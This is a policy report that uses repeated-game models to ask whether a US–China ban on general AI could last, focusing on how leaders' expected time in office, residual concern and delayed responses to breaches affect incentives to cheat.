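# Short-tenured leaders and the stability of a long-term ban on general AI

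## A ban on general AI as a repeated game

An AI ban is an agreement between states not to develop general AI beyond a set level, while narrow tools such as self-driving software remain legal. People who propose a ban mainly fear that developers will build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, and lose control of it. No court or police force could make the United States or China keep such an agreement. A ban between them would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each country keeps it because breaking it would leave that country worse off.

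Whether a state gains from breaching the ban depends partly on its patience, because the benefits come soon and most of the harm comes later. Many of the presidents, prime ministers and party leaders who make this decision expect to leave office within a few years, while a ban might need to last for decades. Political economists have modelled how a leader's expected time in office affects which promises a country can keep. Expecting to leave soon often weakens a leader's restraint, but under some conditions it strengthens it. These models build on a simple game between two states.

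### The four payoffs

The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two states each choose whether to cooperate by keeping the ban or defect by developing the forbidden systems. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, an article on cooperation between nations, use the usual letters and numbers for the four possible outcomes.

| Payoff | What the two states do | Meaning under an AI ban | Example value |
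|---|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | This state defects, the other cooperates | A secret advance | 4 |
| R (reward) | Both cooperate | Mutual restraint | 3 |
| P (punishment) | Both defect | An open race | 2 |
| S (sucker's payoff) | This state cooperates, the other defects | Being overtaken | 1 |

If China keeps the ban, the United States gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by advancing in secret. If China breaks the ban, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. The United States does better by breaking the ban in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both keeping the ban. If the states play the game only once, a promise beforehand changes nothing, because each would still gain by breaking it.

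The payoff numbers are conventional, and nobody has measured them for AI. Their ordering is also open to dispute. T > R means that a state would rather win alone and in secret than live under the ban. Someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers, would deny that, and without T > R the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

### How repetition can sustain restraint

States deal with each other year after year, so each can make its future conduct depend on what the other has done. The harshest way to do this is the grim trigger, in which a state cooperates until the other side defects and then never cooperates again. A state that breaks the ban against a grim-trigger opponent gets the payoff T once and is then in an open race permanently.

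To compare that with keeping the ban, one needs a price for waiting. The discount factor, $\delta$, is the value today, between 0 and 1, of one unit of payoff received one period later. A unit two periods away is worth $\delta^2$, and so on. A state that keeps the ban for ever, facing another that does the same, receives

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}.$$

A state that breaks it today receives

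$$T + \delta P + \delta^2 P + \dots = T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}.$$

The ban holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by $(1-\delta)$ gives $R \ge (1-\delta)T + \delta P$, and collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives the condition

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus $R-P$, the amount the cheater loses in every later period because a race has replaced restraint. With the values in the table, the threshold is $(4-3)/(4-2) = 1/2$. At that level of patience, keeping the ban and breaking it are both worth 6. At $\delta = 0.9$, keeping it is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 22.

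If a secret advance is worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold rises to $(10-3)/(10-2) = 7/8$. A state with $\delta = 0.8$ would comfortably keep the first agreement but break this one, because cheating yields 18 and restraint yields 15. McGillivray and Smith treat the 10 as a shock that lasts for a single period, which is enough to break the agreement because the cheater collects T only once. A thirty-year ban must survive its most tempting year, so the average temptation is a poor guide to how patient states must be.

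Fear of the race, by contrast, makes the ban easier to sustain. If T is again 4, but an open race is a disaster worth −6 and being overtaken is slightly worse at −7, the threshold falls to 1/10, and even a very impatient state keeps the ban.

These thresholds are the most favourable possible, because no strategy punishes harder than the grim trigger. If it cannot hold two states to an agreement in this game, no other strategy can. Actual conditions are less favourable. As McGillivray and Smith note, many scholars object that the strategy assumes perfect information, and one misread signal would end cooperation permanently. The strategy also assumes that the injured state can still race once it discovers the breach.

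### What the discount factor measures

McGillivray and Smith explain the discount factor $\delta$ with money. A person with a $\delta$ of 0.7 would accept seventy cents now in place of a dollar next period. Interpreting $\delta$ therefore requires knowing how long a period lasts. A player with a discount factor of 0.97 per year values a payoff ten years away at about 74% of its face value. A player with a discount factor of 0.97 per month has a yearly factor of $0.97^{12}$, or about 0.69, and values the same payoff at under 3%. The first player would give up far more today than the second to avoid a disaster ten years away.

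In the grim-trigger calculation, a period is the time for which a cheater enjoys T before the other side responds. If the response comes within a month, the monthly player's discount factor of 0.97 exceeds even the threshold of 7/8, so the player cooperates. If a breach goes unanswered for a year, the discount factor falls to 0.69 and the same player cheats.

Players may discount future rounds because the game might end, as well as because they are impatient. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a repeated race in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe play costs 1, unsafe play moves a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, and the final prize is 100. After the fifth round, and after each later one, the game ends with probability 0.2. The discount factor is therefore 0.8, the chance that the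 game continues, and an average game lasts nine rounds. Even a player who cares as much about the next round as this one might value it at four fifths, because it may not happen.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. A lower discount rate (a $\delta$ closer to 1) favours pacing over racing, as do faster progress in safety research and a greater hazard from the technology. Firms and states differ in many ways, but patience works in the same direction here as in the grim-trigger condition.

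### What states would have to sustain

The most detailed draft of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit any training run using more than $10^{24}$ FLOP (arithmetic operations in total). That limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, which by the paper's figures took about four times as much. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth roughly half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Narrow applications would stay legal.

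The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would steadily weaken a ceiling on computation alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After ten years at that rate, the ceiling would stop very little, so maintaining the ban would take a lot of continuing effort. Progress can also jump. They estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. In the game, such a discovery could suddenly raise T, in a year that no negotiator can predict.

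The draft agreement has no fixed end date. Its restrictions would stay until AI development no longer carries catastrophic danger, "potentially decades", and one suggested condition for lifting them is a research field with a years-long record of solving the problem of control. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially but might still be too short. They also concede that keeping the agreement in place as long as necessary "may not be practical", since leaders could come to fear a rival's covert project more than the end of the agreement. The draft therefore aims for a ban of several decades but gives no grounds for confidence that it would last that long.

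Plan A, the course recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, requires less time. *AI 2040* is a scenario by a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its July 2026 launch post (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments act. The two countries make their deal in 2029. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade-press account, they then let AI advance in stages to the level of top human experts, hold it there from 2035 while safety research matures, and loosen the limit from 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a study of how growing computing power shortens the time left to respond to a breach, gives the same dates.

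The full pause therefore lasts five years, and the whole period of managed restraint lasts about eleven. The limit on AI capability is also far higher than in the 2025 draft. When the pause begins, AI does about 85% of the work in the scenario's economy, so Plan A permits very capable general systems but forbids superintelligence. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the delay as a cautious decade spent solving the control problem, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the project prefers this course to a complete and permanent halt, which it calls Plan S.

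The two governments may not accept even the shorter plan. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time for its firms to catch up, and that these concessions are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If both governments did accept a deal, it would still have to last. If, for illustration, it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 77% chance of surviving for five years and only about a 21% chance of surviving for thirty.

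### A moratorium between two unitary states

Some theorists hold that a ban needs less patience than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, because it may serve each state's interest from the start. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If control holds, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets $1-W$, where W runs from 0 to 1 and measures the winner's advantage. If control fails, both get $-C$. Control fails with a probability of 15% if a racing state wins, and never if a pausing state wins. But pausing slows a state down, which lowers its chance of winning against a rival that races.

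The outcome depends mostly on C. Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with technological uncertainty at the low level that Roussel and colleagues use in their first example ($\sigma = 0.1$). Racing against a rival that pauses lifts a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Their formulas then give the following results:

- If C is below about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.
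- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects a race. This is the world of Trust, where diplomacy can decide the matter.
- Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, in what they call Safe Harmony.

A fourth world, Subversion, can arise only when the states are unequal. In it, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes restraint more likely. Doubling $\sigma$ lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2.

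The model doesn't account for patience. The states choose only once, so there is no discount factor $\delta$, and the win and the catastrophe count in full however far off they are. The model also leaves out the length of the pause. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins safely, which describes a careful delay better than a ban lasting decades.

The two approaches can be combined. Suppose that the same two states faced this choice afresh in every period, which Roussel and colleagues do not model. With C at zero, the states' payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and the grim trigger needs a $\delta$ of about 0.72. It needs a $\delta$ of only 0.24 when C equals the value of a safe win, and no patience when C is 1.6. The more the people in charge fear losing control, the less patient they need to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this fear is growing, and point to opinion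 polls, open letters and the new government safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but it does not establish that C has passed any threshold. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat nations as rational actors. Among their model's limits, they mention the four-year American presidential cycle, which can favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. Under Plan A's timetable, an American president who first takes office in January 2029 and signs the deal that year must leave by January 2037, three years before the pause is due to end. Until then, every year brings an exit hazard, the probability that a leader in office now has left office by the next period. The country will live with what happens after a leader leaves, but the leader deciding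 whether to keep the ban may give those years much less weight than the country's citizens do. The condition $\delta \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$ sets a minimum level of patience, and whether it is met may depend on whether $\delta$ is the leader's discount factor or the country's.

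## How a leader's time in office becomes a discount factor

The derivation below turns a leader's expected time in office into a discount factor. It is original to this report, but its elements are standard in political economy.

### A leader who cares only while in office

Start with the most selfish case, a leader who counts the country's payoffs while in office and ignores them afterwards. Suppose that this leader faces the same exit hazard, $h$, every year. A unit of payoff next year would be worth $\delta$ to a leader who was sure to be there. The chance of still being there is $1-h$, so the unit is worth only

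$$\delta(1-h).$$

This is the leader's effective discount factor. A unit $t$ years ahead is worth $\delta^t(1-h)^t$, because the leader must survive every year in between.

If $\delta = 0.97$ and $h = 0.2$ a year, the leader has a 33% chance of still holding office in five years and an 11% chance in ten. The leader's effective discount factor is about 0.78. A payoff ten years away is worth 8% of its face value to this leader and 74% to the country.

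A leader with a discount factor of 0.78 would keep a long ban, since that is well above the threshold of 1/2 found with the textbook payoffs. The exit hazard could rise to 48% a year before this leader would break the agreement. If an open race is a disaster with a payoff of −6, almost any leader would keep it.

Short tenure matters only when the prize for cheating is large or the other side is slow to respond. If a secret advance is worth 10, the threshold discount factor is 7/8, so the leader would break a ban that the country would keep. The same happens with the ordinary prize of 4 if the rival takes three years to respond, because each period then lasts three years. The leader's discount factor for a whole period is $0.776^3$, or about 0.47, while the country's is 0.91.

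### Adding concern for the years after office

Few leaders are as selfish as that. Let $\omega$ be residual concern, the weight from 0 to 1 that a leader gives to the country's payoffs after leaving. In year $t$ the leader is still in office with probability $(1-h)^t$ and counts the payoff in full. Otherwise the leader counts a fraction $\omega$ of it. Adding the two cases and discounting for time gives the weight on a payoff $t$ years ahead:

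$$w_t = \delta^t\left[\omega + (1-\omega)(1-h)^t\right].$$

Breaking the ban gains $T-R$ now and loses $R-P$ in every later year. The leader therefore complies when

$$\frac{T-R}{R-P} \le \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} w_t = \omega\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} + (1-\omega)\,\frac{\delta(1-h)}{1-\delta(1-h)}.$$

The left side measures the temptation in years of lost cooperation. It is 1 with the textbook payoffs and 7 when a secret advance is worth 10. The right side is an average of the country's patience and the selfish leader's, weighted by $\omega$. If $\omega = 1$, tenure has no effect and the condition reduces to the earlier one for a unitary state.

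| With δ = 0.97 and h = 0.2 a year | ω = 0 | ω = 0.25 | ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a payoff 1 year ahead | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Weight on a payoff 10 years ahead | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Weight on a payoff 30 years ahead | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the weights from year 1 onwards | 3.5 | 10.7 | 32.3 |
| Constant discount factor with the same sum | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Largest prize T the leader would refuse (R = 3, P = 2) | 6.5 | 13.7 | 35.3 |

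A leader who gives the years after office a quarter of their full weight ($\omega = 0.25$) is three times as patient as one who ignores them, and would refuse the prize of 10. The smallest $\omega$ at which a leader would refuse it is about 0.12.

This leader's discount rate falls over time, so the constant factor of 0.91 in the middle column is only a summary. Next year's payoff loses 18% of its value, but far in the future, when the leader will almost certainly have left office, each further year takes off only about 3%. Such a leader can sincerely want a ban to hold in the 2050s and still find it burdensome this year. The pattern resembles present bias, which Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* studies in environmental policy.

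Published models often avoid the question by setting $\omega$ to 1. In the article that supplied the payoffs for the basic game, McGillivray and Smith consider a leader who breaks an agreement and loses office for it. This leader goes on counting the country's later payoffs in full, and loses only the office value, $\Psi$, which is what a leader gains each period from holding office. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace*, make the same choice in a model of war between democracies and autocracies. With $\Psi$ for office value, their leader's total payoff is

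$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t I_t \Psi + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t \pi_t,$$

where $I_t$ is 1 while the leader holds power and 0 afterwards, and $\pi_t$ is the leader's payoff from what the two countries do. Since $I_t$ multiplies only the office value, a war twenty years after retirement hurts a former leader as much as it would hurt a serving one. Time in office can then affect a leader's conduct only through the wish to keep the job.

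Conconi and colleagues also let leaders differ from citizens in a way unrelated to time, by assuming that a leader counts only a fraction $\alpha$ of what fighting costs the country. Suppose that a surprise attack wins 30% of the other country's wealth and that fighting costs 20% of one's own wealth. A leader who counts the whole cost keeps the peace if $\delta$ is at least 1/3, while one who counts half of it does so only if $\delta$ is at least 2/3. Similarly, a leader who gives little weight to the public's share of the danger could be bad at upholding an AI ban even with a lifetime in office.

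The compliance condition is simplified by holding $h$ fixed, as if breaking the ban had no effect on the leader's chances of staying in office. The condition also depends on successors keeping the ban, but a leader who expects the next government to break it has less to lose by breaking it first. Both leaders must satisfy the condition, so a very patient government in Beijing cannot make up for an impatient one in Washington, or the reverse.

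### When the leader knows the leaving date

If the hazard is constant, a leader's expected remaining time in office stays the same from year to year. A leader who faces $h = 0.2$ can expect four more years after the current one, whether on the first day in office or after a decade. A leader with a fixed leaving date has less time left each year.

Suppose such a leader is certain to serve until that date and has no residual concern. With eight years left to serve, including the current one, the sum of the weights is 6.2. With four years it is 2.8, and with two it is 0.97, just short of the 1 that the textbook payoffs require. In the final year it is zero, so any gain from cheating, however small, is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

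The problem can begin well before a leader's final year, because the other side also knows when the term ends. If China expects the American president to break the ban in the last year of a term, it has a reason to break it the year before. The president can foresee this and break it earlier still, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Sahuguet and Conconi, in *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, examine two long-lived countries whose policymakers serve limited terms that begin and end at different times. They find that the countries can sustain full cooperation only if their policymakers can run for re-election.

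Residual concern makes the most difference here. If the leader in the example has an $\omega$ of 0.25, the sum starts at 12.7 with eight years to serve and falls only to 8.1 in the final year. An $\omega$ of 0.03 is enough for a leader to refuse the ordinary prize of 4 in that year, but refusing a prize of 10 takes about 0.22, nearly twice what a leader facing the constant hazard needs. If $\omega$ is 1, as Conconi and colleagues set it, a last-term leader needs no more patience than an autocrat who can never lose office.

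Term limits do not always determine when a leader leaves office. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, reports that presidents increasingly get around them. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda stayed in power by removing them. A president who hopes to do the same faces something closer to an ongoing risk of losing office than a fixed deadline, and so has a longer time horizon than the constitution implies.

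### How long elected leaders last

The standard source on tenure is Archigos, a dataset that identifies the person who actually held power in each country. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, in *Introducing Archigos*, cover 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. They usually count the prime minister as the leader in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state. The mean time in office is 1,523 days, a little over four years, but the median is 729 days, about two years. One leader in twenty lasts less than three weeks, and one in twenty lasts more than sixteen years.

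Those figures mix elected politicians with kings and dictators. *The Half-life of Leaders and the Half-life of Regimes* (2012), a blog analysis, separates them by combining Archigos with data on how each country chooses its rulers. Half of the leaders who come to power through competitive elections leave office within about two years, compared with about twelve years for absolute monarchs. If the hazard is constant, a half-life of two years corresponds to an exit hazard of about 0.29 a year.

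Burke's *Economic Growth and Political Survival* (2011) suggests about the same rate for a more recent period. Its data cover 160 countries from 1963 to 2001 and exclude natural deaths and removals by foreign states. Democracies changed leaders about three times a decade and autocracies about once. The rate for democracies implies a hazard of roughly 0.3 a year.

The example value of 0.2 therefore somewhat overstates how long elected leaders stay in office. Raising it to 0.3 cuts the selfish leader's sum from 3.5 to 2.1, which still passes the textbook test. With an $\omega$ of 0.25, the sum falls only from 10.7 to 9.7, because most of it comes from the years after office. Once leaders have some residual concern, the size of that concern affects the sum much more than their exact tenure does.

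The blogger thought the survival curve looked exponential, as it would if the hazard were constant, but had not tested this. The pooled Archigos figures rule out a single constant hazard for all leaders. A constant hazard that produced the mean of 1,523 days would put the median near 1,060 days, but the actual median is 729. More leaders leave almost at once, and more stay for decades, than a single constant hazard would produce. Differences between countries could explain this pattern even if each leader's own hazard were constant. Burke's results fit this explanation. After he controls for country, year, age, elections and other factors, the number of years a leader has already served has no significant effect on the chance of leaving.

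Elections and term limits have an effect in his results, so a constant hazard is at best an average over the electoral cycle. Tenure also varies with the type of leader. According to the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, populist leaders stay in office on average twice as long as other democratically elected leaders and are nearly five times as likely to last more than ten years.

Newer versions of the data run to the end of 2015 (Archigos 4.1) and to 2023 (the QoG Institute's *Number of years the leader in office continuously*). For individual AI powers, one can count departures directly. Between Eisenhower's inauguration in January 1953 and Biden's departure in January 2025, thirteen American presidencies ended in 72 years, a rate of about 0.18 a year. Eleven ended in the January after an election, and the other two ended with Kennedy's assassination and Nixon's resignation.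 The average hazard in the United States is close to the example value of 0.2, but nearly all of the risk falls on one day every four years.

Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and the constitution bars him from winning a third. That known end date describes his position better than a constant hazard of leaving office does, and in October 2026 it is a little over two years away. Xi Jinping has led the Chinese Communist Party since November 2012 and has no fixed leaving date. In Britain, home of the AI developer Google DeepMind, five prime ministers left office between May 2010 and July 2024, about 0.35 a year.

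Based on tenure alone, then, the United States would be the less reliable party to a ban with China for the rest of this presidential term. That conclusion depends on $\omega$ being low, and $\omega$ is much harder to observe than a leader's dates in office.

### Why leaders might care about what follows them

Legacy is the obvious reason for a leader to care what happens to the ban after leaving office. A president who signed it might want it remembered as a success, and would lose some reputation if it later collapsed. A leader who inherited the agreement has less of this motive. Burke remarks that national leaders commonly try to distinguish themselves from their predecessors, and ending a predecessor's treaty is one way to do that. Legacy could also favour a breach, since some leaders would rather be remembered for winning the race to superintelligence than for preventing it.

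Loyalty to a party can also extend a leader's horizon, though only partly. If a leader gives half weight to later years in which the same party governs and none to years in which its rivals do, and each side governs half the time, $\omega$ is about 0.25. Ideology may extend the horizon further, because a leader who believes that superintelligence would be a catastrophe wants the ban to hold whoever is in power. But $\omega$ only multiplies the payoffs as the leader sees them, so someone who is convinced that the country must lead in AI whatever the consequences may care a great deal about the distant future and break the ban for that reason.

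Leaders also have lives and families after office. A president who retires at 65 may live for another twenty years, and their children and grandchildren will live longer. If a race ends in a superintelligence that kills everyone, former presidents and their families will die too, whereas lost export markets or slower growth would hardly affect them. So a single value of $\omega$ for all payoffs is probably too simple. Leaders who fear extinction may give nearly full weight to the risk that it happens after they leave, while heavily discounting the ban's ordinary economic costs and benefits.

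There is little evidence on the size of $\omega$. McGillivray and Smith assume it is 1 rather than estimating it, as do Conconi and colleagues. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it concerns a leader's own fate after office, which is different from $\omega$.

Archigos records whether each leader went into exile, was imprisoned or was killed by successors within a year of leaving office. About 75% suffered none of these, but only about 20% escaped punishment when domestic opponents removed them by irregular means such as a coup. Goemans and colleagues think these differences in leaders' fates may explain why decades of studies have found only weak support for the theory that leaders who are about to lose power gamble on conflict to save themselves. Those studies commonly assume that losing office is the worst that can happen to a leader, but a leader who expects prison or death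 has a much stronger reason to gamble than one who expects to retire safely.

If Goemans and colleagues are right, leaders do think beyond their last day in office, but about their own safety, which may have little to do with the country's payoffs. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister who resigned over his country's responsibility in the Srebrenica massacre and went on to well-paid seats on the boards of several large companies. Elected leaders in rich countries who can expect that kind of retirement after a serious policy failure have little personal reason to worry about what happens to a treaty once they have gone.

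The behaviour of last-term leaders is more direct evidence. If $\omega$ were zero, they would have no reason to keep a peace they could gain from breaking, and we would expect them to start more conflicts than long-serving autocrats. Conconi and colleagues find no significant difference between the two groups in records of military disputes between 1816 and 2001. This is evidence against an $\omega$ of zero, but it is not decisive. Legislatures, generals and parties may restrain a leader who has no personal stake in the future, and most pairs of countries have little to gain from fighting. The comparison also cannot distinguish an $\omega$ of 0.2 from an $\omega$ of 1, and whether a ban holds might depend on that difference if the gain from cheating is large.

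### Whether voters are any more patient

Voters may be impatient too, although the argument so far treats the country as patient and only the leader as impatient. They might prefer cheaper services, higher wages and a lead over China this decade to a lower risk of disaster in the next. In McGillivray and Smith's model, leaders and citizens want the same things from the other country, so if a leader would like to break an agreement that a grim trigger protects, the citizens would too.

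Burke's findings give the objection some support. He uses changes in export prices, foreign demand and the weather to isolate growth that a leader did not cause. One extra percentage point of such growth lowers the leader's chance of leaving office the following year by about 1.1 percentage points. The people who keep or remove leaders, in both democracies and autocracies, seem to respond to last year's economy even when the leader was just lucky. Conconi and Sahuguet show in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* that a bias towards recent events can also distort cooperation between states, since policymakers may then have an incentive to collude to win re-election.

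However, voters can have short memories without having a low discount factor. They might judge leaders on last year's economy because they know little else about them, yet still care a good deal about the world in 2050.

Burke's estimate can also be used to estimate roughly how much a ban might shorten a leader's horizon by slowing the economy. If the ban lowered annual growth by one percentage point, the exit hazard would rise from 0.2 to about 0.21, and the selfish leader's sum would fall from 3.5 to 3.3. The effect is small unless the ban slows growth by far more than that. This assumes that giving up the gains from AI would affect a leader's survival as falls in commodity prices did in the twentieth century.

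A better reply to the objection is that voters may discount the future as steeply as politicians do, but they don't lose their stake in the country at the next election. An entirely selfish voter with the same $\delta$ of 0.97 and a 1% chance of dying each year has an effective discount factor of 0.96, compared with 0.78 for the selfish leader. The exit hazard is an extra discount that comes with the leader's job, however much the public discounts the future.

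Conconi and colleagues draw on a similar argument from Immanuel Kant, who thought that people who must risk their own lives and possessions in a war would be slow to start one. Citizens would likewise suffer if an AI race ended in disaster. But they would also receive many of the early benefits of breaking the ban, and many of them may not believe in the dangers of superintelligence as they do in the harms of war.

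If voters really are impatient, concern for the country can do less to restrain any leader, so the objection does not make short-tenured leaders safer. With $\delta$ at 0.85 instead of 0.97, even a leader with an $\omega$ of 1 has a sum of only 5.7. That is enough to make the leader refuse the ordinary prize of 4, but not a prize of 10, which the voters themselves would want to take.

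## How soon a breach of an AI ban pays and how soon it is answered

A leader's expected time in office affects the decision to break a ban only through when the consequences arrive. The benefits may come at once or after years of spending, and the other side may respond within weeks or never. A leader who expects to leave soon gives most weight to whatever comes first. A short expected tenure therefore encourages cheating when the benefits come before the spending and any response, and discourages it when the benefits come later.

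### When the prize comes first

Suppose that the other side takes L periods to respond to a breach, instead of one as in the basic game. The cheater then collects T for L periods and P for ever afterwards. Writing x for the leader's effective discount factor, keeping the ban is at least as good as breaking it if

$$\frac{R}{1-x} \ge \frac{T(1-x^L)}{1-x} + \frac{x^L P}{1-x}.$$

Multiplying by $(1-x)$ and collecting terms gives

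$$x^L \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The right side is the grim-trigger threshold of the basic game. Each extra period of delay multiplies the left side by x again, which matters far more for an impatient leader than for a patient one. The table shows the longest delay at which each would still keep the ban, again assuming that the leader's exit hazard is 0.2 a year.

| Payoffs (R = 3) | Threshold | Selfish leader (x = 0.776) | Same leader with ω = 0.25 | Country (x = 0.97) |
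|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prize (T = 4, P = 2) | 1/2 | 2.7 years | about 13 years | 23 years |
| Large prize (T = 10, P = 2) | 7/8 | 6 months | about 18 months | 4.4 years |
| Ordinary prize, disastrous race (T = 4, P = −6) | 1/10 | 9 years | about 65 years | 76 years |

With the large prize, the other side has about six months to detect the breach, confirm it and restart its own programme. If the exit hazard is 0.3, the selfish leader's limits fall to about 1.8 years for the ordinary prize and four months for the large one.

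A known leaving date can remove the deterrent altogether. A president who has eighteen months left and does not care about later years loses nothing from a response that takes two years to arrive, so even a small gain is reason enough to break the ban.

Cooperation can in principle survive delays in learning of a breach. The folk theorem is a family of results showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend it to games in which news of the other side's moves arrives after a random lag. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) does the same for a fixed lag. Both results assume sufficiently patient players, and a leader close to leaving office may not be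 patient enough.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people cooperate much more when cheating can be answered quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had people play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs accumulated throughout. When play was continuous, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When play was divided into eight steps, cooperation was less than half as common, and in one-shot games it almost vanished. With one-second steps, cooperation came close to the continuous level. People discount future payoffs very little over a minute, so they probably cooperated because a fast response leaves little to gain from cheating. But these players could see each other's moves, whereas a state that breaks an AI ban will try to hide the breach.

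### When the costs come first

A secret AI programme needs chips, power, buildings and staff who keep quiet, and it may produce nothing valuable for years. If the prize arrives after five years, it is worth about 28% of its full value to the selfish leader, 43% to a leader with an ω of 0.25, and 86% to the country. The leader who authorises the programme bears the cost and the risk of exposure, but a successor will probably collect the prize.

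A delayed prize can still be followed by a delayed response. Let the programme cost c a year for D years, then pay T for L years until the other side responds. The leader keeps the ban if

$$c\,(1-x^D) \ge x^D\left[(T-R)-(T-P)\,x^L\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is positive when the leader fails the earlier delay condition. A shorter horizon makes both the response and the prize seem more remote, which increases the bracket but reduces $x^D$. Either effect can be larger. With the large prize of 10 and a five-year wait, the leader keeps the ban if the programme's yearly cost is at least the amount shown here.

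| Time before the other side responds | Selfish leader | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0 |
| 5 years | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 years | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Never | 2.7 | 43 |

If the response takes a year, the country would not cheat even if the programme were free, but the selfish leader would cheat unless it cost enough. If the response takes about six years, the two are equally tempted. If nobody ever responds, the selfish leader would pay up to 2.7 a year for the prize, and a patient government would pay up to 43, many times the yearly value of the ban.

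So short tenure strengthens restraint only when the gains from breaking the ban arrive slowly and last a long time. A breach that led to a controllable superintelligence, and with it permanent dominance, would bring gains of this kind. In that case, a government that expects to be in power for decades could be more dangerous than one that expects to leave office soon.

A catastrophe could also arrive after the leader has gone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips with built-in devices for verifying how people use them, give a simple condition for a stable agreement between two blocs. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race at 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting if

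$$U(W)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{doom})\bigr)\,P(W\mid D) < 1,$$

where $U(W)$ is the value of winning, $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $P(W\mid D)$ is the chance that the first defector wins. Fast detection keeps that last number near one half. With their example values of 1.5 for winning and 10% for catastrophe, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 0.74.

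The blocs in the model have no leaders and do not discount the future. A leader who expected to enjoy the victory in office and be gone before any catastrophe would ignore the 10% chance of one, and the chance of winning needed to justify defection would fall to 0.67. The difference grows with the danger: if the chance of catastrophe were one in three, a bloc that counts the whole future would not defect even if it were certain to win, but this leader would still defect at any chance of winning above 0.67. This assumes the leader does not mind dying in the catastrophe a few years later, which few would accept.

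### How the response window shrinks

A response to a breach is useless once the cheater has gained a decisive advantage. Gan models the time available to respond before that point (the response window) and finds that it shrinks during a pause even when both sides comply.

The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means absorbing the leader's methods. Diffusion supplies 81% of its progress at first but fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. In a mutual pause, both countries freeze their capability but keep accumulating chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power to close the same gap. The follower's catch-up time falls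 from 12 months if it starts when the pause begins to 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

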